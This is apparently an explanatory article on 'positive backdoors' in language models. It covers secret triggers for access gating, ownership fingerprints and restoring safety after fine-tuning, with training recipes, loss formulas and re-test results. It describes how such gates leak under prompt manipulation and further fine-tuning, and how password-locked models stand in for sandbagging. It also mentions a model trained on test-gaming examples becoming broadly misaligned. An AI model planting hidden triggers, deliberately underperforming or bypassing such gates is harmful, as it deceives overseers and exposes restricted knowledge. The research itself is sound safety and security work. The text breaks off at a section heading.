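# Positive backdoors: hidden triggers used to control access, prove ownership and enforce safety in language models

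## What is a "positive backdoor", and how is one trained into a language model?

A positive backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the owner of a language model trains into it for protection. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, often a string of random-looking text. Researchers have proposed using such triggers to unlock restricted knowledge for authorised users, to prove that someone copied a model, and to keep a model safe after customers have trained it further. Backdoors began as a form of attack, in which someone plants a flaw in a model so that it misbehaves on command, and the word "positive" marks the change of purpose. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to drop the label and call the mechanism "Secret Alignment".

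### Weights, fine-tuning and system prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It builds an answer by repeating this step. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as a set of questions and good answers. LoRA, a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights instead.

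Customers fine-tune models too. Some download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it on their own machines. Others upload a dataset to a company such as OpenAI, which runs the training and lets the customer query the fine-tuned model.

An operator can also steer a model without any training by placing a system prompt before the user's message. Users usually cannot see the prompt, so it is a convenient place for a trigger.

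Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access and can inspect the model, retrain it or remove parts of it. Someone with black-box access can only send queries and read the replies. A hidden behaviour that black-box users cannot bypass may still disappear if someone with the weights retrains the model.

### One question, two answers

In Li and Kim's definition, a model answers a query q with a response r1. When the same query follows a secret s, written s + q, the model answers with r2, which may differ from r1 or even contradict it. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for protective and other useful backdoors, expresses the same idea as a rule with a trigger T, an activation check A and a desired behaviour U. If A detects T in the input x, the model outputs U(x). Otherwise it outputs f(x), its ordinary answer.

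A language model has to learn that rule from examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer would write a line of code that compares the password with a stored copy and rejects anything else. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates the idea with two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and the other detecting the trigger, and a final layer that chooses between their outputs. Whoever plants the backdoor usually cannot add a second network, because the model's design is already fixed, so training has to build the trigger detector into the same weights that do everything else. How sharply the detector separates the true trigger from a near miss depends on the training examples.

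### The training, step by step

Suppose a company has a model that knows pharmacology well and wants it to give dosing advice only to pharmacists. The company chooses the trigger "velm oru tachin pesk", gives it to pharmacists, and then writes training examples like the following (the company and the examples are invented).

| Row | System prompt | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | velm oru tachin pesk | What is the highest safe daily dose of drug A? | The full dosing advice |
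| 2 | (empty) | What is the highest safe daily dose of drug A? | A polite refusal |
| 3 | (empty) | Why is the sky blue? | A normal explanation |
| 4 | velm oru tachin pesk | Why is the sky blue? | The same normal explanation |

Rows 1 and 2 are identical except for the trigger. Row 3 keeps the model from refusing everything, and row 4 teaches it that the trigger makes no difference outside the restricted subject. The company would write many such rows with different questions. Real datasets don't need to be large. For each behaviour in their benchmark, Li, Zhao and colleagues use 200 ordinary examples and 200 triggered ones.

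During fine-tuning, the training program takes a few examples and computes a loss for each, which measures how far the model is from the target answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next few examples, going through the whole dataset several times.

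To plant a backdoor, the trainer adds up two losses:

total loss = average of −log p(y | x) over the ordinary examples + λ × average of −log p(y′ | s + x) over the triggered examples

Here x is a question, y its ordinary answer, s the trigger, y′ the answer that should follow when the trigger is present, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. The first term preserves the untriggered behaviour, including the refusal in row 2, and the second teaches the triggered behaviour. λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. Suppose the ordinary loss starts at 0.2 and the triggered loss at 4.0. With λ = 1, the triggered examples account for nearly all of the total, so the early updates mostly teach the new behaviour. With λ = 0.05, the two terms are equal. A high λ makes the trigger more dependable but protects the model's ordinary answers less.

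Training a positive backdoor into a model takes little computing. Li and colleagues needed about two and a half minutes per behaviour to train a Meta Llama model with eight billion weights, using LoRA.

### Why the examples have to contrast

A dataset made only of copies of row 1 would have the trigger and a dosing question in every example, so it would not show which of the two the full answer depends on. The rows without the trigger show that it depends on the trigger.

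Evidence from November 2026 shows how much this contrast matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors as a danger in *Homeopathic Learning*, but their experiments isolate the ingredient that a protective backdoor also needs. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" had found that a trait can still pass from one copy of a model to another through unrelated data like this.

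A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these 5,000 lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 contrasting lists, which the normal model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the Michael lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Using twenty times as many Michael lists without contrasting data raised the rate to at most 4%. When the researchers deleted the names from all examples, the rate fell to zero in each of nine settings. It also fell to zero when they replaced the contrasting lists with general instruction data. The contrasting examples therefore work when they closely resemble the triggered ones but lack the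 trigger.

To explain the result, Clarke and colleagues propose a small regression model with two features, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name). Fine-tuning tends to stay close to the original model, and so it favours whichever explanation of the data needs the smaller change. The task takes up most of each example and the name only a word, so crediting the German trait to the task is cheaper. An ordinary question from Michael involves no number list, and the trait stays out of sight. The added lists rule this explanation out, because they contain the task without the trait. That leaves the name. In the formula, the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

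L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

where n is the number of triggered examples, m the number of contrasting ones, and q, between 0 and 1, how closely the contrasting examples resemble the triggered ones. The constants a and c stand for the resistance to crediting the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 and with 5,000 triggered examples, L is about 0.03 without contrast and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched examples. The authors picked those constants by hand, so the nearness to 72% proves little. The formula does reproduce the shape of the measured curves. It does not explain why another small model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 triggered examples with no contrast at all.

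When an owner plants a protective backdoor, the triggered examples openly show the desired behaviour, so the model will learn it even without ordinary examples for contrast. The risk of leaving those out is that the behaviour spreads to every prompt. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on 90 examples of a persona produced the persona with and without the trigger, while adding 3,000 ordinary examples confined it to prompts with the trigger.

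The trained behaviour can also appear without the exact trigger. In another of their experiments, the triggered examples showed a model gaming a test under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on a mixture that included these examples, 15.7% of the model's answers under that exact prompt were misaligned (harmful in a broader way than the training examples were). Under a similar prompt that was not in the training data, the figure was 9.5%, compared with 5% for the model without this training. The German experiment compared "Michael" only with very different names, not near copies, so it cannot show how closely a name must match the trigger. All of the language-model results come from two small models.

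### From attack to protection

*BadNets* drew attention to backdoors as an attack on image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. A dishonest trainer adds images with a small mark and a wrong label to the training set. In the best-known example, the network reads traffic signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so the customer would not notice the backdoor. Even after a backdoored network was retrained on Swedish signs, it performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. The durability that harms a victim is useful to an owner who wants a mark that survives copying.

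Adi, Baum and colleagues drew that conclusion a year later in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), promising to "turn this curse into a blessing". In their scheme, a model's owner picks a secret set of inputs and deliberately assigns them wrong labels. A model counts as backdoored if it is correct on nearly all other inputs and gives the assigned wrong labels on nearly all of the secret ones. If a suspect model gives the same wrong labels, the owner has evidence of copying. Adi and colleagues also defined a lasting mark as one that nobody without the secret set can remove while keeping the model accurate, unless they do enough work to have trained an equally accurate model from any starting point.

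Later surveys called these uses of backdoors "positive". *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes "positive applications" of backdoor attacks, starting with watermarking. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) has a section on "positive purposes", which range from proving ownership to checking whether a company has deleted a user's data. It also warns that stealing a model may alter or remove the owner's mark.

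In *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models that users fine-tune to classify text. Their triggers were a rare string such as "cf" or an unlikely phrase such as "green idea nose". A sentiment classifier built on the marked model would label any review "positive" if it contained the phrase. To stop part of the phrase from acting as a trigger, they added examples that contained only some of its words and kept the correct label, an early use of contrasting data. A practical weakness was that the owner had to know in advance what kind of task users would train the model for.

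In 2024 three proposals carried the mechanism over to models that write free text:

- SudoLM, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, uses a secret key to unlock restricted knowledge.
- Instructional Fingerprinting, from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), uses secret inputs with a fixed reply to identify copies of a model.
- BackdoorAlign, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, uses a hidden prompt to bring back safe answers after a customer's fine-tuning.

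SudoLM's key is ten random tokens long and BackdoorAlign's hidden prompt is 150. Both teams chose random text because nobody is likely to guess it or type it by accident. BackdoorAlign also uses a two-part loss, but it adds up the losses of all examples instead of averaging each group. The customer's uploaded data supplies the ordinary examples, and the provider adds a few triggered ones with safe answers. The team's main experiment used 100 uploaded examples and 11 added ones, which corresponds to λ = 0.11 in the formula above. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker's harmful examples may strengthen the link between trigger and safety, because they all lack the trigger and so contrast with the provider's examples.

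### Three purposes, three adversaries

The proposals may use the same mechanism, but each has to stop a different adversary. In security research, a threat model is a statement of who the adversary is and what that person can do.

| Purpose | Who holds the trigger | The adversary | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gating | The owner and the users it authorises | A user without the key who wants restricted answers | Send any query and read the reply, but not see or change the weights |
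| Proof of ownership | The publisher, who keeps it secret until a check | Someone who takes a released model and passes it off as their own | Fine-tune the weights in any way, then publish them or offer only a query service |
| Safety after fine-tuning | The service provider, who adds it to every system prompt | A customer who uploads harmful examples to weaken the model's refusals | Choose the fine-tuning data and send queries, but not run the training or edit the provider's prompt |

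The trigger also has a different purpose in each case. In access gating, it unlocks behavior that the model withholds by default. In BackdoorAlign, it makes the model behave safely, and the provider has to attach it to every conversation because the model may be unsafe without it. A fingerprint does nothing useful for the user and serves only as evidence of ownership.

Two real cases and an experiment support the worries behind the table. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two ownership cases from 2024. In January, an employee of a business partner put an internal model of the French company Mistral online. Later that year, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew its model after critics showed that it was derived from another group's work without credit. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a GPT model on ten harmful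 examples through OpenAI's own service undid its safety training for less than $0.20 in fees.

According to Xu and colleagues, researchers used to call a mark that the owner plants in a model a "watermark" and a trait that the model already has a "fingerprint". Many now call both fingerprints and use "watermark" mainly for signals in the text that a model writes.

### How to judge a hidden behaviour

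*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* set out six properties a good fingerprint should have. Li and Kim adapted them into a common test for all three purposes.

| Property | What a tester checks | A typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether the trigger produces the intended behaviour | Share of triggered inputs with the right response |
| Harmlessness | Whether the model keeps its general abilities | Scores on standard tests without the trigger, before and after |
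| Persistence | Whether the behaviour survives later training | The effectiveness test again, after more fine-tuning |
| Efficiency | How much data and computing the method needs | Number of extra examples and training cost |
| Robustness | Whether the behaviour holds up under changed wording and deliberate attack | Rate of false activations and of successful bypasses |
| Reliability | Whether the method creates new risks in real use | Case by case |

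The terms in the last two rows vary in meaning between papers. The fingerprinting paper uses reliability more narrowly, to mean that a publisher should not be able to claim a model it never released. Xu and colleagues, who list five properties of their own, count survival of fine-tuning under robustness. Two papers can therefore both report a "robust" method after testing different things.

Li and Kim also tie the properties to the three standard goals of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorized users can get protected information, and it fails if the pharmacology model gives dosing advice without the key. Integrity means that nobody can bypass or rewrite the rule, and it fails if a customer's training data overrides the provider's safety trigger. Availability means that legitimate users get normal service, and it fails if the model starts refusing harmless questions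 or gets worse at arithmetic.

Li and Kim's re-test, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies the six properties to SudoLM, Instructional Fingerprinting and BackdoorAlign (which they call SafeTrigger). They ran nearly all of it on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the models used in the original work, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison. For SudoLM, they gated about 7,300 medical conversations in one test and facts about 20 of 200 invented authors in another. For the fingerprint, they trained the model on eight secret inputs, eight near misses with a neutral reply and 112 ordinary examples. For BackdoorAlign, they mixed 100 harmful examples with 11 triggered safety examples. They repeated the original papers' measurements where these existed and designed new tests where they didn't. They also made a few spot checks on newer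 models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B), but none for SudoLM. They worked from the original code for the other two methods, but report that they found no official code for SudoLM and rebuilt it from the paper's description, so differences between their SudoLM figures and the original ones could come partly from the rebuilding.

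## Can a secret key decide who gets to see what a model knows?

Much like the invented pharmacology model above, SudoLM gives a full answer to a user with the key and refuses everyone else. Liu and colleagues, who presented it at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, were responding to safety training that gives every user the same refusals. A licensed doctor may have a good reason to ask about a prescription drug, and the model may well contain the answer. Training and maintaining separate models for experts and the public would take more work, so the team tried to build both levels of access into one set of weights.

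### Public and privileged knowledge

The method deals with parametric knowledge, meaning what a model has absorbed into its weights, as distinct from documents that someone pastes into the prompt. The owner sorts this knowledge into a public part, κ_pub, and a privileged part, κ_priv. With λ for the key (not the weighting factor in the loss formula above) and x for the question, the intended behaviour is

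f(λ, x) = f(λ, x | κ_priv, κ_pub) if the key is present

f(λ, x) = f(x | κ_pub) if it is not

where the bar means "drawing on". A privileged question without the key should get a refusal, because public knowledge alone cannot answer it. The formula describes what the owner wants. The network itself has one set of weights and no boundary between the two kinds of knowledge.

The owner makes a key by picking ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The published example is a jumble of word fragments from several languages. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the key in the user's message instead, the model treated the key as part of the question and tried to decipher it.

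### Training on pairs of answers

The loss described earlier rewards a single target answer. SudoLM instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a pair of answers to each question, one that the model should prefer and one that it should reject.

| Question | Key in the system prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | Detailed answer | Refusal |
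| Privileged | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |

For privileged questions with the key, the loss is

L_priv = −log σ( β · log[ f_θ(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x) ] − β · log[ f_θ(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. f_θ(y | λ, x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to answer y given the key λ and the question x. f_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. β sets how much a departure from the frozen copy counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss for public questions, L_pub, has the same form without λ, and the total loss is L_priv + L_pub.

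Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. This training changes how likely the model is to give each answer, but does not delete the knowledge behind the rejected one.

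Taken literally, the two terms don't cover a privileged question asked without the key, which is the case the gate is meant to handle. The description of the training data includes this case, with refusal as the preferred answer. Li and Kim followed that description when they rebuilt the method, using every privileged question once with the key and once without.

### Medical questions and invented authors

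The first experiment restricted access to a whole subject, medicine. Liu and colleagues took about 7,320 exchanges from ChatDoctor, a dataset of patients' questions to an online medical forum and doctors' replies, and treated them all as privileged. They kept 20% for testing and had GPT-4 write 1,000 non-medical questions to serve as public ones.

The second experiment restricted access to particular facts. It used TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, made for research on removing knowledge from models. Because the authors are invented, the team first fine-tuned each model until it had memorised all 200. They then made the answers about 20 authors available only with the key and left the other 180 authors public. This restriction is harder to learn because questions about restricted authors look just like questions about public ones.

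The team scored each model on whether it answered or refused. Precision is the share of the model's answers that it was supposed to give. Recall is the share of the questions it was supposed to answer that it did answer. The first two rows below show, for reference, a model with no gate and a model that refuses all privileged questions even with the key.

| Model | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: precision | Medicine: recall | TOFU: accuracy | TOFU: precision | TOFU: recall |
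|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60.00% | 60.00% | 100% | 90.91% | 90.91% | 100% |
| Always refuses privileged questions | 60.00% | 100% | 33.33% | 90.91% | 100% | 90.00% |
| SudoLM, Llama-2-7B | 99.70% | 99.50% | 100% | 96.09% | 98.26% | 97.43% |
| SudoLM, Llama-2-13B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.13% | 99.88% | 98.07% |
| SudoLM, Llama-3-8B | 99.80% | 99.67% | 100% | 94.75% | 98.88% | 95.30% |

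The TOFU scores overstate how well the gate works, because the model should answer most of the test questions. It should answer 4,000 (3,600 about public authors and 400 about restricted authors with the key) and refuse only 400, which are the same restricted questions without the key. A model with no gate gets 4,000 out of 4,400 right, or 90.91%.

An owner who wants to keep secrets needs to know the leak rate, the share of restricted questions that the model answers without the key. The paper does not list it, but it can be calculated from the other figures. Llama-2-7B had a recall of 97.43%, so it answered about 3,897 of the 4,000 permitted questions. Those were 98.26% of all its answers, so it gave about 3,966 in total. The other 69 answers went to people without the key, which is a leak rate of 17% on the 400 restricted questions. With 69 leaks and 103 wrongful refusals, the model handled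 96.09% of the 4,400 questions correctly, which matches the published accuracy.

The same calculation gives about 43 leaks for Llama-3-8B (11%) and about 5 for Llama-2-13B (1%). In the medical test, where two in five questions called for a refusal, all three models leaked less than 1%. SudoLM therefore separated medicine from everything else very well in its developers' own tests. In the test on individual authors, two of the three models leaked more than a tenth of what they should have withheld, although the table of answer quality lists only "Refusal" for the models without the key.

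That table does support the claim that authorised users lose little. GPT-4 scored Llama-2-7B's medical answers at 84.1 with the key and 82.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's wording and the reference answer was 0.933 with the key and 0.947 after ordinary fine-tuning. General ability barely changed in the medical experiment, where Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, went from 45.8 to 45.2 without the key. In the TOFU experiment it dropped to 42.6, but memorising the authors had already lowered it to 42.3 before the gate was added.

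### Li and Kim's re-test

Li and Kim's rebuilt version worked much less well. They kept the original key and trained for three rounds with 7,320 examples chosen at random from Alpaca, a public general instruction dataset. They then fine-tuned the gated models on either Alpaca or Dolly, another general instruction dataset, to imitate an owner updating a model after release.

The leak rates in the next table are calculated, like those above. The share of test questions that a model should answer can be worked out from accuracy, precision and recall, and is 75% for medicine and 95% for TOFU at every stage.

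| Experiment | Stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | After SudoLM training | 93.0% | 99.89% | 90.76% | 0.3% |
| Medicine | After more training on Alpaca | 71.52% | 76.13% | 90.35% | 85% |
| Medicine | After more training on Dolly | 85.99% | 88.81% | 93.03% | 35% |
| TOFU | After SudoLM training | 67.4% | 96.81% | 67.92% | 43% |
| TOFU | After more training on Alpaca | 70.76% | 94.94% | 73.11% | 74% |
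| TOFU | After more training on Dolly | 78.85% | 94.96% | 82.09% | 83% |

In the re-test on medicine, the rebuilt gate leaked almost nothing when users asked directly, as in the original test. But it refused about 9% of the questions it should have answered, while the original refused none. The choice of public questions may explain part of this difference. GPT-4 wrote the original ones to be non-medical, while the re-test used a random sample of general instructions, which can include everyday questions about health.

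Further fine-tuning did the most damage. A model with no gate would score 75% on this medical test, and after training on Alpaca the gated model scored 71.52%. It gave out most of the restricted answers and still refused a tenth of the permitted ones, although neither dataset was chosen to break the gate. Accuracy on TOFU rose after the same treatment because the model had become readier to answer everything, including restricted questions, and answering is correct for 95% of that test. Users of a black-box service cannot fine-tune the model behind it, so the danger here comes from the owner's own updates. The owner would have to train the gate again after each one.

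Controlling access this way takes more training data than other hidden behaviours. The medical gate needs each of the 7,320 restricted questions twice, plus at least 7,320 public ones. That comes to about 22,000 examples before setting any aside for testing, compared with 128 for the fingerprint in the same re-test.

In Li and Kim's medical experiment, adding public data reduced wrongful refusals but increased leaks. When they doubled and then tripled the number of public examples, recall rose from 90.8% to 92.7% and then 93.6%, so fewer users were wrongly refused. Precision fell from 99.9% to 98.2% and then 97.9%. They call this drop slight, but on the same test mixture it means the leak rate rose from about 0.3% to about 5% and then 6%. An owner can choose how to balance refusals against leaks, but no amount of public data in these runs improved both.

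General ability fell more than in the original experiment. With the medical gate, the MMLU score fell from 41.83 to 36.46, although most other scores stayed level and arithmetic improved. With the TOFU gate, the score on a test of easy science questions fell from 76.30 to 64.14, and arithmetic fell from 13.49 to 6.14. The TOFU comparison is somewhat unfair to SudoLM because the baseline was plain Llama-2-7B, which had not memorised the 200 authors. In the original experiment, memorising them had by itself lowered the MMLU score by three and a half points.

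Authorised users also got poor answers. On questions about the restricted authors, the gated model was right 42.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning, and it often made up details about them. The original overlap score of 0.933 was not a reliable way to detect these errors, because it counts shared words. If the reference answer is "She was born in Lisbon in 1961" and the model writes "She was born in Madrid in 1961", six of the seven words match even though the answer is wrong.

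There are two reasons for caution about the re-test. Li and Kim used a rebuilt SudoLM, although the original paper refers readers to a GitHub page for its code. One of their figures is also hard to accept. Their table on attacks gives a direct leak rate of 66.94% on TOFU before any attack, but the precision of 96.81% in their main results implies about 43%, or only about 22% if the test had the original mixture of 4,000 questions to 400. The attack table also has the model wrongly refusing 14.5% of questions, while the recall in the main results implies 32%. Both discrepancies suggest that the model in the attack table answers more freely than the one in the main results, so the two tables may come from different training runs. The medical figures are consistent, at 0.27% in the attack table and about 0.3% by calculation.

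The safest reading is that the medical gate can work as described on direct questions, and that gating individual facts is unreliable even in the original results. The collapse after further fine-tuning is large and the numbers are consistent, but they come from one rebuilt system on one small model.

### Why guessing the key is the wrong test

To test whether an outsider could gain access, Liu and colleagues made 10 wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 random tokens) and added them to the start of privileged questions. All three models refused every time in both experiments. The team concluded that only an exact match grants access.

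Testing thirty random strings cannot show that only the exact key works. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible ten-token keys, and a random one will almost certainly share nothing with the real one. The test shows that the models do not accept just any gibberish, but not whether they would accept a key with nine correct tokens out of ten, or with the right tokens in the wrong order. The training pairs as described contain either the true key or no key, so they include no nearly correct keys that a model could learn to reject.

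The result is also odd given the leak rates. Llama-2-7B refused all the restricted TOFU questions when given a wrong key, but answered about 17% of them when given no key. An unfamiliar string in the system prompt may make the model more likely to refuse, or the team may have counted refusals differently in the two tests. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

The larger problem is that an attacker doesn't need the key. An encrypted file can't be read without its key, because the key is part of the calculation that turns the scrambled data back into text. SudoLM leaves the dosing advice and the authors' biographies in the weights in usable form. The same weights produce both the refusal and the answer, and training makes the refusal more likely when the key is absent. Anything else in the prompt that makes the answer more likely again can therefore get around the refusal, and an attacker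 can try as many prompts as the service allows. Increasing the number of possible keys doesn't reduce the number of prompts that would work.

Li and Kim found that prompt manipulation raised the medical leak rate from 0.27% to 45.73%. The attacker had only black-box access, which is the situation SudoLM is meant for. On TOFU the rate under attack was 85.56%, but the starting figure is doubtful, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

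A better test of the gate would therefore keep the key secret and let skilled attackers vary everything else, which the original paper does not do.

### Does the gate cover the subject or the dataset?

Both teams tested the medical gate on questions from the same dataset they had used for training. Those questions share a recognisable style, in which a worried patient greets a doctor, describes symptoms and asks what to do. A model could score well by refusing messages in that style, without learning to refuse medical questions in general.

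In a related project with a confusingly similar name, *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI models to give medical and legal answers to an expert called Alice and refuse them to a layman called Bob. In the simplest version, the system prompt stated who was asking. They trained the models on 2,000 ChatDoctor questions, along with legal and general ones, and also tested them on other medical questions.

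| Medical questions from Bob | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on stated roles | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned on stated roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from ChatDoctor | 100% refused | 100% refused | 100% refused |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 69.6% refused | 1.0% refused | 0.0% refused |
| Medical parts of MMLU | 63.6% refused | 18.4% refused | 0.6% refused |

The access control appears perfect on ChatDoctor but barely works on exam questions. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning even made it much less effective than a plain instruction. The model had apparently learned to recognize forbidden ChatDoctor messages and allowed everything else.

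These models used a stated role instead of SudoLM's random key and were trained without preference pairs, so the figures do not carry over directly. They do show that a model can score perfectly on held-out questions from its training dataset and still leave the subject almost unprotected. Nobody has published an equivalent test for SudoLM. An owner who wants to restrict medical knowledge would need to test the method on exam questions, case notes, casual chat and other languages before relying on it.

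Saha and colleagues got better results with a less obvious signal. Their system checks the user's login, and a small language model then rewrites every question, using one set of less common words for Alice and another for Bob. The large model learns to tell the two vocabularies apart. With this signal, GPT-4o refused all of Bob's MedQA questions, and GPT-4.1-mini refused 63.8%. GPT-4o also answered slightly fewer of Alice's MedQA questions, 94.6%, down from 100%. Because every message passes through the rewriting step, Bob cannot choose the signal that reaches the large model.

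### A password that everyone shares

Even if no prompt could bypass SudoLM's access control without the key, the key itself would be a weakness, because all authorised users share one fixed key. If a single pharmacist posts it online, anyone who copies it gets the same access. Changing the key means retraining the model and giving the new key to every legitimate user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both the risk of leaked keys and the inflexibility of a fixed one, and suggest several keys with different levels of access as future work.

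He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) argue in *LOCKET* that secret passwords make poor credentials for a paid service because customers can pass them on and attackers might guess them or extract them from the model. They add that someone who has the weights can restore locked abilities by fine-tuning, which matters more when a password locks the whole model. In their design, the service identifies each customer through an ordinary account, then attaches small sets of added weights that make the model refuse whatever that customer has not paid for.

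A SudoLM owner could use part of this idea by keeping the key on the server and adding it to the system prompt after a user logs in, so that users have no key to leak. But the login would then tell users apart, and the trained gate would only have to recognise restricted questions. A random ten-token string would have little advantage over any other internal signal, and attacks on the prompt would still be possible.

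Later designs have moved in this direction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, assume that users are authenticated securely outside the model. They regard the restricted knowledge as too entangled with the model's general abilities to separate cleanly, so their method instead adjusts the model's internal activity while it processes a question. It first records the model's typical activity for each department in a company, such as finance or legal, then pushes the current activity towards the pattern for the user's department and away from the others.

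In the attack test, users pretended to hold a different role. Against Llama-3-8B, 90.3% of these attempts succeeded with no permission rules, 27.8% with the rules written into its system prompt, and 9.3% with the new method. The new method is a large improvement, but about one attempt in eleven still succeeded, which is a high rate for a company that wants to protect its payroll data.

The two levels of access in SudoLM are also too few for many organisations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that training a model to refuse works when access is simply allowed or forbidden, but works poorly with several roles and ranks. They tested four hospital roles with four permission levels each, so two people could ask the same question about the same record and properly receive different amounts of detail. Their method changes the model's internal activity instead of retraining the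 whole model, and it leaked restricted details in 0.0% to 2.5% of cases. The sensitive material in that test came from documents supplied with the question, whereas SudoLM tries to control knowledge already in the weights.

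## Can a whole skill or model be locked behind a password?

SudoLM's key controls access to particular subjects or facts. Other researchers have used similar training to lock an entire skill, such as writing code, or to make a whole model useless without the trigger. How well these locks hold depends mainly on whether an attacker can train the model or only send it queries.

### Password-locked models

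The best-known locks of this kind were built for safety research, not to protect products. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by measuring what it can do, but they can miss a dangerous skill if the evaluators' prompts do not bring it out, perhaps because the model is "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid skills in models to test whether evaluators' methods could recover them. An earlier blog post by a Redwood Research researcher, *Password-locked models*, also proposed using such models to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Li and colleagues nevertheless list password-locked models next to SudoLM as a form of access control, so how well they resist unlocking also matters.

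A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the password is present and a much weaker one when it is absent. For questions x and a password pwd, the training set is

D_lock = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, strong answer to x)}

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The model never refuses, but without the password it makes a poor attempt, so a user may not realise a lock exists. Greenblatt and colleagues also put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples, including sentences close in meaning to the real one. SudoLM's training pairs did not include similar but wrong passwords.

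The team locked four skills, then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password.

| Skill | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good answers needed to recover most of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Solving competition maths problems | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
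| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

Locking the coding skill took about 1,500 problems, each with a weak and a strong answer. Training the model repeatedly on one good answer was often enough to unlock it. Exam questions required more good answers, probably because the model learns much less from a single letter than from a full page of working.

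Unlocking one skill tended to unlock others. Training on one branch of maths restored all the others, and a model locked on both maths and code regained both after training on examples of only one. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although the effect varied between subjects on MMLU. An owner who sells maths and coding under separate passwords therefore can't count on one staying locked after someone unlocks the other.

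An attacker may not need to supply good answers. In one experiment, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round, and the team trained it on the 64 best. This restored most of the skill at coding and at explaining errors. It worked poorly for maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

Greenblatt and colleagues list several limits of their study. Abilities that are hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than ones behind a simple trained rule. The locked models had also been trained to give strong answers, which may have made those answers easier to recover. The team made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and did not study a developer who actively defends the lock against fine-tuning. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training could still be unlocked,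 but this took two to four times as many examples.

### Repeats from 2025 and 2026

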